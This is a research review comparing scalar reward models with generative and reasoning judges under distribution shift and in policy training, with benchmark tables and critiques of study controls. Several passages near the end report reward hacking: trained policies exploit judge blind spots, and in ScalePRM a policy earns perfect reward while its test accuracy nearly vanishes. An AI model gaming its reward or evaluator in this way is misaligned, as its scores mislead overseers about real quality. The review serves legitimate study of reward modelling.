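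The judges are not clearly better at ignoring style either. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. The scalar model gets 80.0% of these right after training on other languages and 71.1% after training on English, while the reasoning judge gets 75.1% and 72.1%. The choice of training pairs therefore changed the scalar model's accuracy by 8.9 points, while the gap between the two designs was at most 4.9 points.

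Training on the same subject as the test doesn't guarantee good results. A scalar model trained only on the code pairs scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code problems, lower than the 68.5% scored by one trained only on the science pairs. The annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmark scores only correctness.

By the paper's estimate, one analysis takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score. Using 32 votes takes more than 3,200 times as much.

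### Newer benchmarks and larger models

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares its reasoning judge with published reward models on seven benchmarks, six of which came out after the judge's starting model. One of them is RewardBench 2, which covers factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, staying on topic, and handling ties between acceptable answers. Random guessing among its four answers would give about 25%. The table shows percent accuracy for a smaller and a larger model of each kind. All the judges start from the same two Qwen models, which DeepSeek trained to reason. The scalar models are the best 8B one and the only 70B one, and they come from different developers.

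| Reward model | Sizes | Average, smaller | Average, larger | RewardBench 2, smaller | RewardBench 2, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 8B, 70B | 68.7 | 71.8 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Untrained judge | 7B, 32B | 52.1 | 66.7 | 30.5 | 61.5 |
| RM-R1 | 7B, 32B | 57.6 | 70.4 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| RRM | 7B, 32B | 58.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 73.4 |
| The paper's judge | 7B, 32B | 63.4 | 73.0 | 57.6 | 78.7 |

Scalar models clearly outperform the trained judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters, especially on RewardBench 2. They gain 3 points on average from 8B to 70B, while the trained judges gain about 10 to 13 points from 7B to 32B. The paper concludes that generative models benefit more from increased size.

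The trained judges' whole gain may simply come from the larger starting model, since the untrained judge improves by almost 15 points from 7B to 32B, more than any of the trained judges. Preference training added 11 points to the paper's own judge at 7B and only 6 at 32B.

The scalar models' lead at the smaller size is also confounded by model family, because the 8B scalar models are Llama models and the 7B judges are Qwen models. An untrained 8B Llama judge from the same DeepSeek series already averages 57.6%, the same as the 7B RM-R1 after training. The evidence that scalar models improve slowly with size depends on one 70B model with its own training data.

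The 32B judge's 1.1-point lead over the 70B scalar model is also weaker evidence of generalization than it appears, because the judge's training data include pairs from HelpSteer3 and LitBench, a collection of Reddit stories, and both also supply test sets. On the other five benchmarks, the lead is only 0.4 points.

### New subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled comparison across subjects. They trained on solutions to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects, with ten options per question. Each solution is labeled right or wrong, so the results concern correctness rather than preference. From the same starting models, they trained a conventional verifier, which outputs the probability that a solution is correct, and a reasoning judge, which writes ten checks of the solution and averages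 their verdicts.

On new MMLU-Pro questions, the reasoning judge was better overall at choosing among sampled solutions and was not notably worse in any subject. This held for three starting models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues then applied the verifiers without further training to graduate-level science, medical and legal questions. The reasoning judge again did better, with clear gains in medicine and law.

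Lee and colleagues also trained separate verifiers on each subject and tested them on that same subject. Without the other 13 subjects in the training data, the conventional verifiers became much less accurate, while the reasoning judges lost little accuracy and some improved. This is some of the best evidence that a reasoning judge needs fewer labels, but the judge was also trained on written checks, which the conventional verifier lacked. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote about 172,000 checks for the full training set, and Lee and colleagues kept only those whose verdict matched the label. The judge is also 114 times slower than the conventional verifier, taking 0.057 seconds per solution instead of 0.0005.

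Lee and colleagues confirmed that generative verifiers that judge every step separately, as ThinkPRM does, beat conventional verifiers when choosing among math solutions. Across the 14 subjects, though, they were the weakest of the methods compared. One reason is that small errors accumulate. If a verifier wrongly rejects each correct step with an independent probability of 2%, it accepts 82% of correct ten-step solutions but only 36% of correct fifty-step ones. These verifiers also tend to reject solutions in which an early mistake is later corrected.

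Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a step-by-step verifier's squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a verifier that judges the whole solution stays below a fixed bound. The fixed bound adds little, because the proof assumes that the random part of the whole-solution verifier's error doesn't grow with length. Their measurements are more convincing. As solutions get longer, the step-by-step verifiers lose considerably more accuracy than the others.

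Their filter may have made this worse, because it keeps a step-by-step check only if the check's verdicts match the automatic labels. This removes many long solutions from training, so the small label counts reported for ThinkPRM may not carry over to subjects with longer solutions and noisier step labels.

### Taste in stories and poems

Written reasoning can make a reward model less accurate when the labels express taste. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of reward model on the same 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, using readers' votes as labels. Their best Bradley-Terry model and their best verdict-token model both agreed with readers about 78% of the time. The model that wrote out its reasoning agreed 72% of the time, slightly less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no training on these pairs (73%).

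Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise when a model judges a story. But they trained their judge to imitate analyses from GPT-4.1, and Mahan and colleagues found that imitating another model's analyses can make a judge worse than no training. A judge trained on its own analyses might have done better. The distribution shift is also small, because the test stories come from the same forum as the training stories and are mainly just newer. The result is best read as a tie between the scalar and verdict-token models on nearly in-distribution data.

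*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Its benchmark has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, chosen so that neither text has obvious errors or is much longer than the other. According to the abstract, scalar models average 52.7% and generative reward models that write out their reasoning achieve 81.8%. The 81.8% is the English score of one model, a 7B version of RM-R1. The three RM-R1 judges average about 65% over both languages, and the weakest scores 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese.

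Reasoning alone can't explain the best score. Fourteen untrained judges, including strong reasoning models such as o3, averaged 53.9%. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 32B version of RM-R1 scores only 63.7% on the same benchmark. The average for the four scalar models is doubtful because two of them, a 7B math model and a 27B general one, have English results that match to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

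The paper also reports extreme instability between genres, with accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where most scores are multiples of one eleventh. That genre probably contains about 11 pairs, so 18.2% would mean two correct verdicts and 81.8% would mean nine. Chance alone could produce much of that range.

### Other languages

*M-RewardBench* (2024) extends RewardBench to other languages and lists results for 22 of them. URM, a scalar model based on Llama 3.1 8B, averages 76.2%, and Gemma 2 9B as an untrained judge averages 76.6%. URM's accuracy varies much more across languages, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with about 1 for Gemma. URM's lowest score is 64.0% in Hebrew, where Gemma scores 75.0%, and its highest is 79.8% in Spanish.

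Preference training in one language could cause such gaps by teaching a scalar model to rely on cues that are lost in translation. Gemma may also be better at processing Hebrew than Llama. A fair test would compare a scalar model and a judge built on the same language model. Razin and colleagues did this with French and Spanish translations and found that scalar and verdict-token models were almost equally accurate.

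The HelpSteer3 results show good transfer between languages for both kinds of model. The scalar model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which is in English, after training on about 8,000 pairs that included no English. It scored 79.9% when trained on four times as many pairs, all in English. The reasoning judge also did better with the non-English pairs, scoring 84.2% against 82.8%. A scalar model can therefore judge English answers well without English labels, but the best training language depends on the test, since both models scored higher on JudgeBench when trained on the English pairs.

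### Users who want different things

If two users prefer opposite answers from the same pair, a reward model that ranks the pair identically for both is wrong for one of them. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on such differences with answers that vary in style but not in correctness. The best of 24 models picks the preferred answer in 70.0% of pairs, and its accuracy is 49.3% when it has to find the best answer in a larger set.

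The paper finds that scalar models combine accuracy and consistency best, while generative models tend to trade one for the other. This counts against the idea that reasoning in words makes it easier to adapt to a new preference. Reasoning tasks were hard for every kind of model, and even the best scalar model scored only 65.9% on them. The paper attributes this to derivations leaving less room for differences in style, which makes the answers harder to tell apart. But the 24 models differ in much more than their output format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format.

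### Typos, synonyms and translations

A reward model should give the same judgment when a prompt contains a typo or an answer uses different words. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models with ten such changes. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the answers, for example by using synonyms, adding length or translating them.

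Instead of accuracy, they measure how far the model's confidence in the preferred answer falls. For a scalar model, that confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r₁ − r₂). The effect size is

average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the falls.

An average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.25. A sign-flip test checks whether an effect could be due to chance by repeatedly flipping the signs of randomly chosen falls and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

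On ordinary conversation, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered that of 20. The four models with no significant drop under any change were three scalar models with 27 to 34 billion parameters and an implicit model with 13 billion. Only three models in the audit are generative, and all three are general assistants not specifically trained as judges.

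In one comparison that nearly holds the starting model fixed, Zang and colleagues tested both Qwen3 8B as a judge and the Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model built on it. Negative numbers mean that confidence rose.

| Change to the answers | Qwen3 8B, judge | Qwen3 8B, scalar |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Translation | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Added length | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Added structure and formatting | 0.17 | −0.11 |

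The scalar model is more sensitive than the judge to changes in wording but less sensitive to changes in presentation, and neither is more robust overall. Skywork's large and varied training set may have reduced the scalar model's sensitivity to length and formatting.

Effect sizes are also a poor measure of how many verdicts are wrong. If confidence falls by about 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effect size is 1.0, even though hardly any rankings change. A model that starts out very confident can lose a lot of confidence and still rank every pair correctly.

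### How fixed benchmarks mislead

Contamination occurs when test material enters a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Choosing benchmarks newer than the starting model reduces the risk, but a benchmark's text can be much older than its release. LitBench appeared in July 2025, but its test stories date from 2023 onward. HelpSteer3's prompts come from chatbot conversations that ended by April 2024. A language model released in January 2025 could have been trained on text from both, although it is less likely to have been trained on the preference labels.

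Training and test sets can also share a source without sharing any examples. Li and colleagues, for instance, test their reasoning judges on LitBench after training them on a mixture that includes LitBench's separate training set. The test stories are new to the judges, but the judges have been trained on preferences from the same forum. On the same test, a scalar model without that training faces a domain shift that the judges do not.

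Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 helped decide which answers count as better for some of RewardBench's Chat Hard prompts. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences therefore has an advantage on those prompts. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so this advantage could affect many of the experiments that train on UltraFeedback and test on RewardBench.

Benchmark scores become less reliable when developers repeatedly use them to choose between models, even if nobody trains on the benchmark. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a reward model and reports the highest Chat Hard score, that score will be almost 4 points too high on average, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 2 points. The best models now score above 95% on RewardBench, where a few points from luck or tuning can decide their ranking.

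### Searching for disagreements

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, replace the fixed test set with a search for pairs on which two reward models disagree. They sample 1,000 prompts from a pool that a language model has rewritten to make them harder and less familiar, and collect five answers to each. Every reward model scores all the answers, and they rescale its scores to run from 0 to 1. For models A and B, they then look for the pairs of answers with the largest value of

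|(A's score gap) − (B's score gap)|.

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 while reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the gaps are 0.7 and −0.5, and the discrepancy is the difference between them, 1.2. Claude Sonnet 4 decides which answer is better. Ten reward models form 45 matchups, so ten pairs per matchup require 450 verdicts, while judging every pair of answers would require 10,000. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the wins into a ranking of the reward models.

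The order differs sharply from the one on RewardBench 2. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters comes first and agrees with Claude on 91.6% of its contested pairs. The 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which leads many fixed benchmarks, comes last at 24.9%, below a small reward model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023.

An agreement rate of 24.9% means that when this model disagrees most strongly with another, Claude usually agrees with the other model. It does not mean that the model is usually wrong. When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one is right, so the rates have to average about 50%, and they do.

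Claude's own preferences seem to explain only a small part of the result. On 200 of the pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other language models gave nearly the same verdicts. The rescaling is a bigger concern. If a model gives one answer an extremely low score, rescaling makes all its other score gaps small. The pairs with the largest discrepancies are then those on which the opposing model is most confident, which gives that model an advantage. A low rank could therefore partly reflect the shape of a model's score distribution.

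Luo and colleagues also used the method to choose training data. Fine-tuning a scalar model on 4,500 contested pairs labeled by Claude raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 56.8% to 59.9%. They don't report results for fine-tuning on 4,500 random pairs, so the gain could come from the extra labels alone.

All ten competitors are scalar models, so the competition doesn't compare them with generative verifiers. It could include pointwise generative verifiers, which score each answer separately. Comparing one with a scalar model that has the same starting model and training labels would identify the answers on which the output format makes the most difference.

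### Results by kind of shift

| Kind of shift | Study | Better model | How controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, 49B and 70B | Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning judge, because of math and code | Same labels; different starting models and computation |
| New prompts, 7B and 8B | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Scalar | Published models, nothing matched |
| New prompts, 32B and 70B | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Nearly even | Published models, nothing matched |
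| New subjects, right or wrong answers | Lee and colleagues | Reasoning judge | Same starting models and labels; judge also had written checks and over 100 times the computation |
| Newer stories, same forum | Fein and colleagues | Scalar and verdict token tied, reasoning judge behind | Same labels; reasoning judge also had GPT-4.1's analyses |
| Creative writing | *Beyond Correctness* | Reasoning judge, mainly because of one model | Published models, nothing matched |
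| Other languages | *M-RewardBench* | Even on average, untrained judge steadier | Different starting models and training |
| Differing preferences | *RMGAP* | Scalar | Published models, nothing matched |
| Changed wording or format | Zang and colleagues | Depends on the change | One pair with the same starting model; judge untrained |

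## When the trained policy changes the distribution

Training a policy against a reward model changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Comparisons on fixed test sets don't cover this policy-induced shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model must therefore predict existing labels and also stay reliable on the answers that optimization leads the policy to produce.

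Rare mistakes can barely affect a reward model's ranking accuracy and still cause serious errors when the model is used to select answers or train a policy. Suppose a reward model judges most answers well but badly overrates one in 200. Only about 1% of random pairs contain an overrated answer, so ranking accuracy hardly suffers. The chance that a set contains one is 2% for four answers but 71% for 244, and best-of-n sampling will usually select an overrated answer if the set contains one. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy learns to write such answers more often.

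### GRAM as a reward for selection and training

Wang and colleagues tested GRAM with best-of-n sampling on prompts from AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of general instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated between 1 and 244 answers to each prompt, and each competing reward model selected one. Two other reward models then scored the selected answers. The "proxy" was trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, the source of the competing models' training data, and the "oracle" was trained on AlpacaFarm, whose preference data resemble the test prompts.

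The answers the scalar model picked had high proxy scores but lower oracle scores than those the generative models picked. Oracle scores for both the scalar and generative baselines fell once the divergence passed about 3, which corresponds to 54 answers per prompt. GRAM largely avoided this decline.

The proxy and the oracle are both scalar models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the scalar competitor's high proxy scores could reflect its similarity to the proxy. Similarity can't explain GRAM's lead on the oracle, because the oracle is also a scalar model. But the oracle can score unusual answers incorrectly, so its scores only estimate quality.

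The same group then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. With the baseline reward models, the policies' oracle scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores kept rising. With GRAM, both scores rose. GPT-4 also compared the policies with a baseline system. The win rate was 4.6% before reinforcement learning. After it, the win rate was 5.3% with a regularized scalar model, 6.8% with a plain verdict-token model and 12.6% with GRAM.

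The plain verdict-token model's 1.4-point lead is weak evidence, because each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points if the comparison used all 805 AlpacaEval2 prompts. GRAM's lead is much clearer, but GRAM also used label smoothing and was pretrained on unlabeled answers.

The generative models' reward also took a different form: the probability that the new answer beats the policy's own most likely answer to the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that this relative reward makes training more stable. A scalar model could also give a relative reward, by applying σ to the difference between the two answers' scores, but the paper doesn't test this.

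### Better rankings, similar policies

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs more directly by training a scalar model and a reasoning judge from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 preference labels. The judge was much better at ranking the answers in RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but only slightly more useful as a reward for GRPO.

The table shows results for a Llama 8B policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval2 figures are win rates in percent, WildBench figures are scores out of 100 on another set of user requests, and MATH-500 figures are accuracies in percent. The column headings give the reward model's size.

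| Reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B | WildBench, 3B | MATH-500, 3B | AlpacaEval2, 8B | WildBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | 27.4 | 46.6 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 48.7 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Verdict probability, after written reasoning | 31.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Verdict probability, no written reasoning | 32.4 | 51.7 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
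| Wins against the other sampled answers | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Wins against eight reference answers | 35.8 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Wins against eight reference answers, 8 votes | 37.5 | 58.2 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 59.8 |

With 3B reward models, the reasoning judge's probabilities beat the scalar scores by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval2, less than the standard error of about 1.6. Using win counts instead of probabilities adds another 5 points, which puts the 3B judge slightly ahead of the 8B judge with probabilities (36.4 to 35.8).

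Wang, Zhu and colleagues blame the way verdicts are converted into scores. Once a judge has written that answer A is better, it puts nearly all its probability on "A", however small the difference. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers, and the judge gives seven of them a 0.999 probability of being better than the reference answer and the last one 0.998. Because GRPO standardizes rewards within the group, the last answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had clearly lost and the other seven had clearly won. The probability also measures the judge's confidence rather than how much better an answer is, so it can be high even when the difference is trivial.

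Their remedy uses only the judge's comparisons. In one version, the judge compares the eight answers with one another, and each answer earns 0.1 for every win. A consistent ranking gives rewards from 0.7 to 0 and evenly spaced advantages from 1.53 to −1.53. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other ranking does.

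The second version counts each answer's wins against eight reference answers, written by a model that doesn't change during training. The paper presents this as a way to save comparisons, which is true only for groups of more than 17 answers. For a group of eight, it takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28.

In a consistent ranking, win counts don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although the paper also argues that they do. The best answer always has one more win than the second best, whether they differ by a typo or a wrong conclusion. The gain more likely comes from removing the arbitrary differences between probabilities.

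Two missing controls limit what the experiment shows about scalar models. The judge was trained on the human-written explanations in HelpSteer3, but the scalar model was not. The experiment also used the scalar model's raw scores, although they could just as easily have been used to rank the eight answers. *GOPO* (2026) proposes using ranks with scalar models, on the grounds that the Bradley-Terry loss teaches which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is. If scalar models gain as much from ranking, the improvement is no reason to prefer a generative verifier.

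### Comparisons from industry

Companies have published a few direct comparisons, usually to justify a switch to generative rewards. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, who wanted to train a model for creative writing, argue that scalar reward models generalize poorly and are easy to exploit. For instance, policies trained on scalar rewards often add long explanations of how well a text meets the request, even when it doesn't.

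Two policies started from Qwen3-32B-Base. One was trained with a scalar model and the other with a pairwise reasoning judge. The second improved steadily and was more resistant to exploitation, as measured by a separate reward model. But the two runs used different reinforcement learning algorithms as well as different rewards. The scalar run used GRPO. In the other run, the judge compared each answer with one drawn at random from the same group, and the answer earned 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The judge also depended on a scalar model, which helped select its roughly 10,000 training pairs from 30,000.

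With the random reference answer, a group of 16 answers needs only 15 comparisons instead of 120. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative judge to score answers one at a time, which eliminates pairwise comparisons during reinforcement learning.

*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares scalar and generative rewards for search on the shopping site Taobao. The policy reasons step by step about how well a product matches a search query, and a reward model checks steps that have no predefined correct answer. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each relevance grade and averages the results, was 77.04 with ordinary GRPO, 77.31 with an added scalar reward and 77.66 with an added generative one.

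The generative reward's lead of 0.35 points could be due to chance. The paper gives no error bars, but with 13,000 test samples, a plain accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of 0.35 points. Jiao and colleagues also had a practical reason to prefer the generative model, because they couldn't find out why the scalar model gave a particular score.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a technical report on the language model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, reports a much larger difference, but in judging accuracy. The new reasoning judge scores 83.8% on the developers' benchmark, compared with 64.3% for the 8B scalar model behind the previous CompassMax. The benchmark includes pairs of about equal quality, and the developers trained the new judge to declare ties. Scalar scores almost never tie, so the older model could lose points on those pairs unless the developers counted small gaps as ties. The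 report doesn't compare policies trained with each reward model.

### Less accurate judges that train better policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares verdict-token models with reasoning judges in creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov first trained a 32B Qwen3 reference model on readers' votes from LitBench. It gives only a verdict and agrees with held-out votes 79% of the time. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs of stories, and trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. The verdict-token models learned to reproduce the labels directly, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO.

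On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size. A 4B reasoning judge scored 83.2% when trained with GRPO but only 64.7% when trained to imitate analyses by a 32B model, and the untrained judge scored 60.0%. This is further evidence that training by imitation, rather than written reasoning itself, limited Fein and colleagues' judge on the same dataset.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss makes the policy more likely to write stories like it. The reference compared stories from different points in training, and its verdicts were converted to Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with a verdict-token model than with a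 reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with verdict-token model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate verdict-token models trained the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead lies entirely above zero. Their policies led by 126 points on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals account only for which comparisons were used, not for variation between training runs. Each setting has one training run per judge, so repeating the training could give a different result.

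More training can also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4B judge's accuracy on fixed pairs rose from 79.2% after 250 steps of GRPO to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step judge trained the better policy. In another run, a policy's rating from its own 4B reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.

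Raychev and colleagues use the DPO loss to explain how this can happen. Let Δ be how much more the policy favors the better story over the worse one than it did at its starting point. A correct label gives a loss of −ln σ(βΔ), and a wrong one gives −ln σ(−βΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by β∇Δ, where ∇Δ is the gradient of Δ with respect to the policy's parameters. The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on the pair, but ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally.

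Suppose one judge mislabels a random 20% of pairs. Its labels still push the policy in the right direction on average, at 60% of full strength. Another judge mislabels only 10% of pairs, but always because it prefers a sentimental ending. Those errors all push the policy toward sentimental endings, so the policy writes more of them. The second judge is more accurate on the fixed test but could still train the worse policy. Raychev and colleagues did not measure whether their judges' errors differ in this way.

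The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives. The reference is also a verdict-token Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the verdict-token judges that human readers don't have. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with verdict-token judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

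High ratings from the reference also don't guarantee good writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-token judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The study doesn't include a scalar model, so it can't show how a score head would have compared with either kind of judge.

### A reference that reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite when the reference was a reasoning model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on these scores, then trained policies with GRPO, using the judges' scores as the reward. The verdict-token models output only a digit. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives each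 judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict token, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Verdict token, 14B, with criteria written by the reference | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
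| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference on fixed answers doesn't predict whether the policy it trains will keep improving. The two 4B judges' agreement rates differ by less than one point, but only the judge that had imitated the reference trained a policy that the reference rated highly. The policy trained by the 14B verdict-token model with criteria failed, even though that judge agreed with the reference more than any other in the table.

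Liu, Yu and colleagues read a sample of the successful policies' highly rated answers and found that the answers exploited weaknesses in language model judges instead of doing what the user asked. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training, also gave the answers high scores. The reference's scores rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only with reinforcement learning, and judges trained that way also failed in the second study. In both studies, the judges that did better had learned to produce the same kind of output as the reference, which was a bare verdict in one and written reasoning in the other. A judge that closely imitates the reference may share its blind spots, and a policy that exploits them will score well with both. Human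 ratings of the final answers would help separate real improvement from this effect, but neither study collected them.

### Where accuracy still matters

Accuracy remains useful for telling weak judges from strong ones. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the 4B policy's best rating rose from 1,488 with a 4B verdict-token judge to 1,549 with an 8B one and 1,719 with a 14B one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school math problems with judges that couldn't see the correct answers. More accurate judges tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 settings. But no policy's real accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judges accepted more and more of the solutions.

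Even when judges have similar accuracy, the choice between them can determine whether training works. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8B policy in separate runs with Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, the two reasoning judges that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B, the judge built specifically as a reward model, collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

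A policy can still learn to exploit a reward model that writes out its reasoning, even when the answers are checkable. In *ScalePRM*, a policy trained on math with a generative reward model learned to earn perfect scores from it while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The developers stopped this by restricting the format of the policy's solutions. Fixed benchmarks can help developers rule out weak reward models, but choosing among strong ones requires training policies with them and checking the policies' answers with people or tests that the reward model did not influence.
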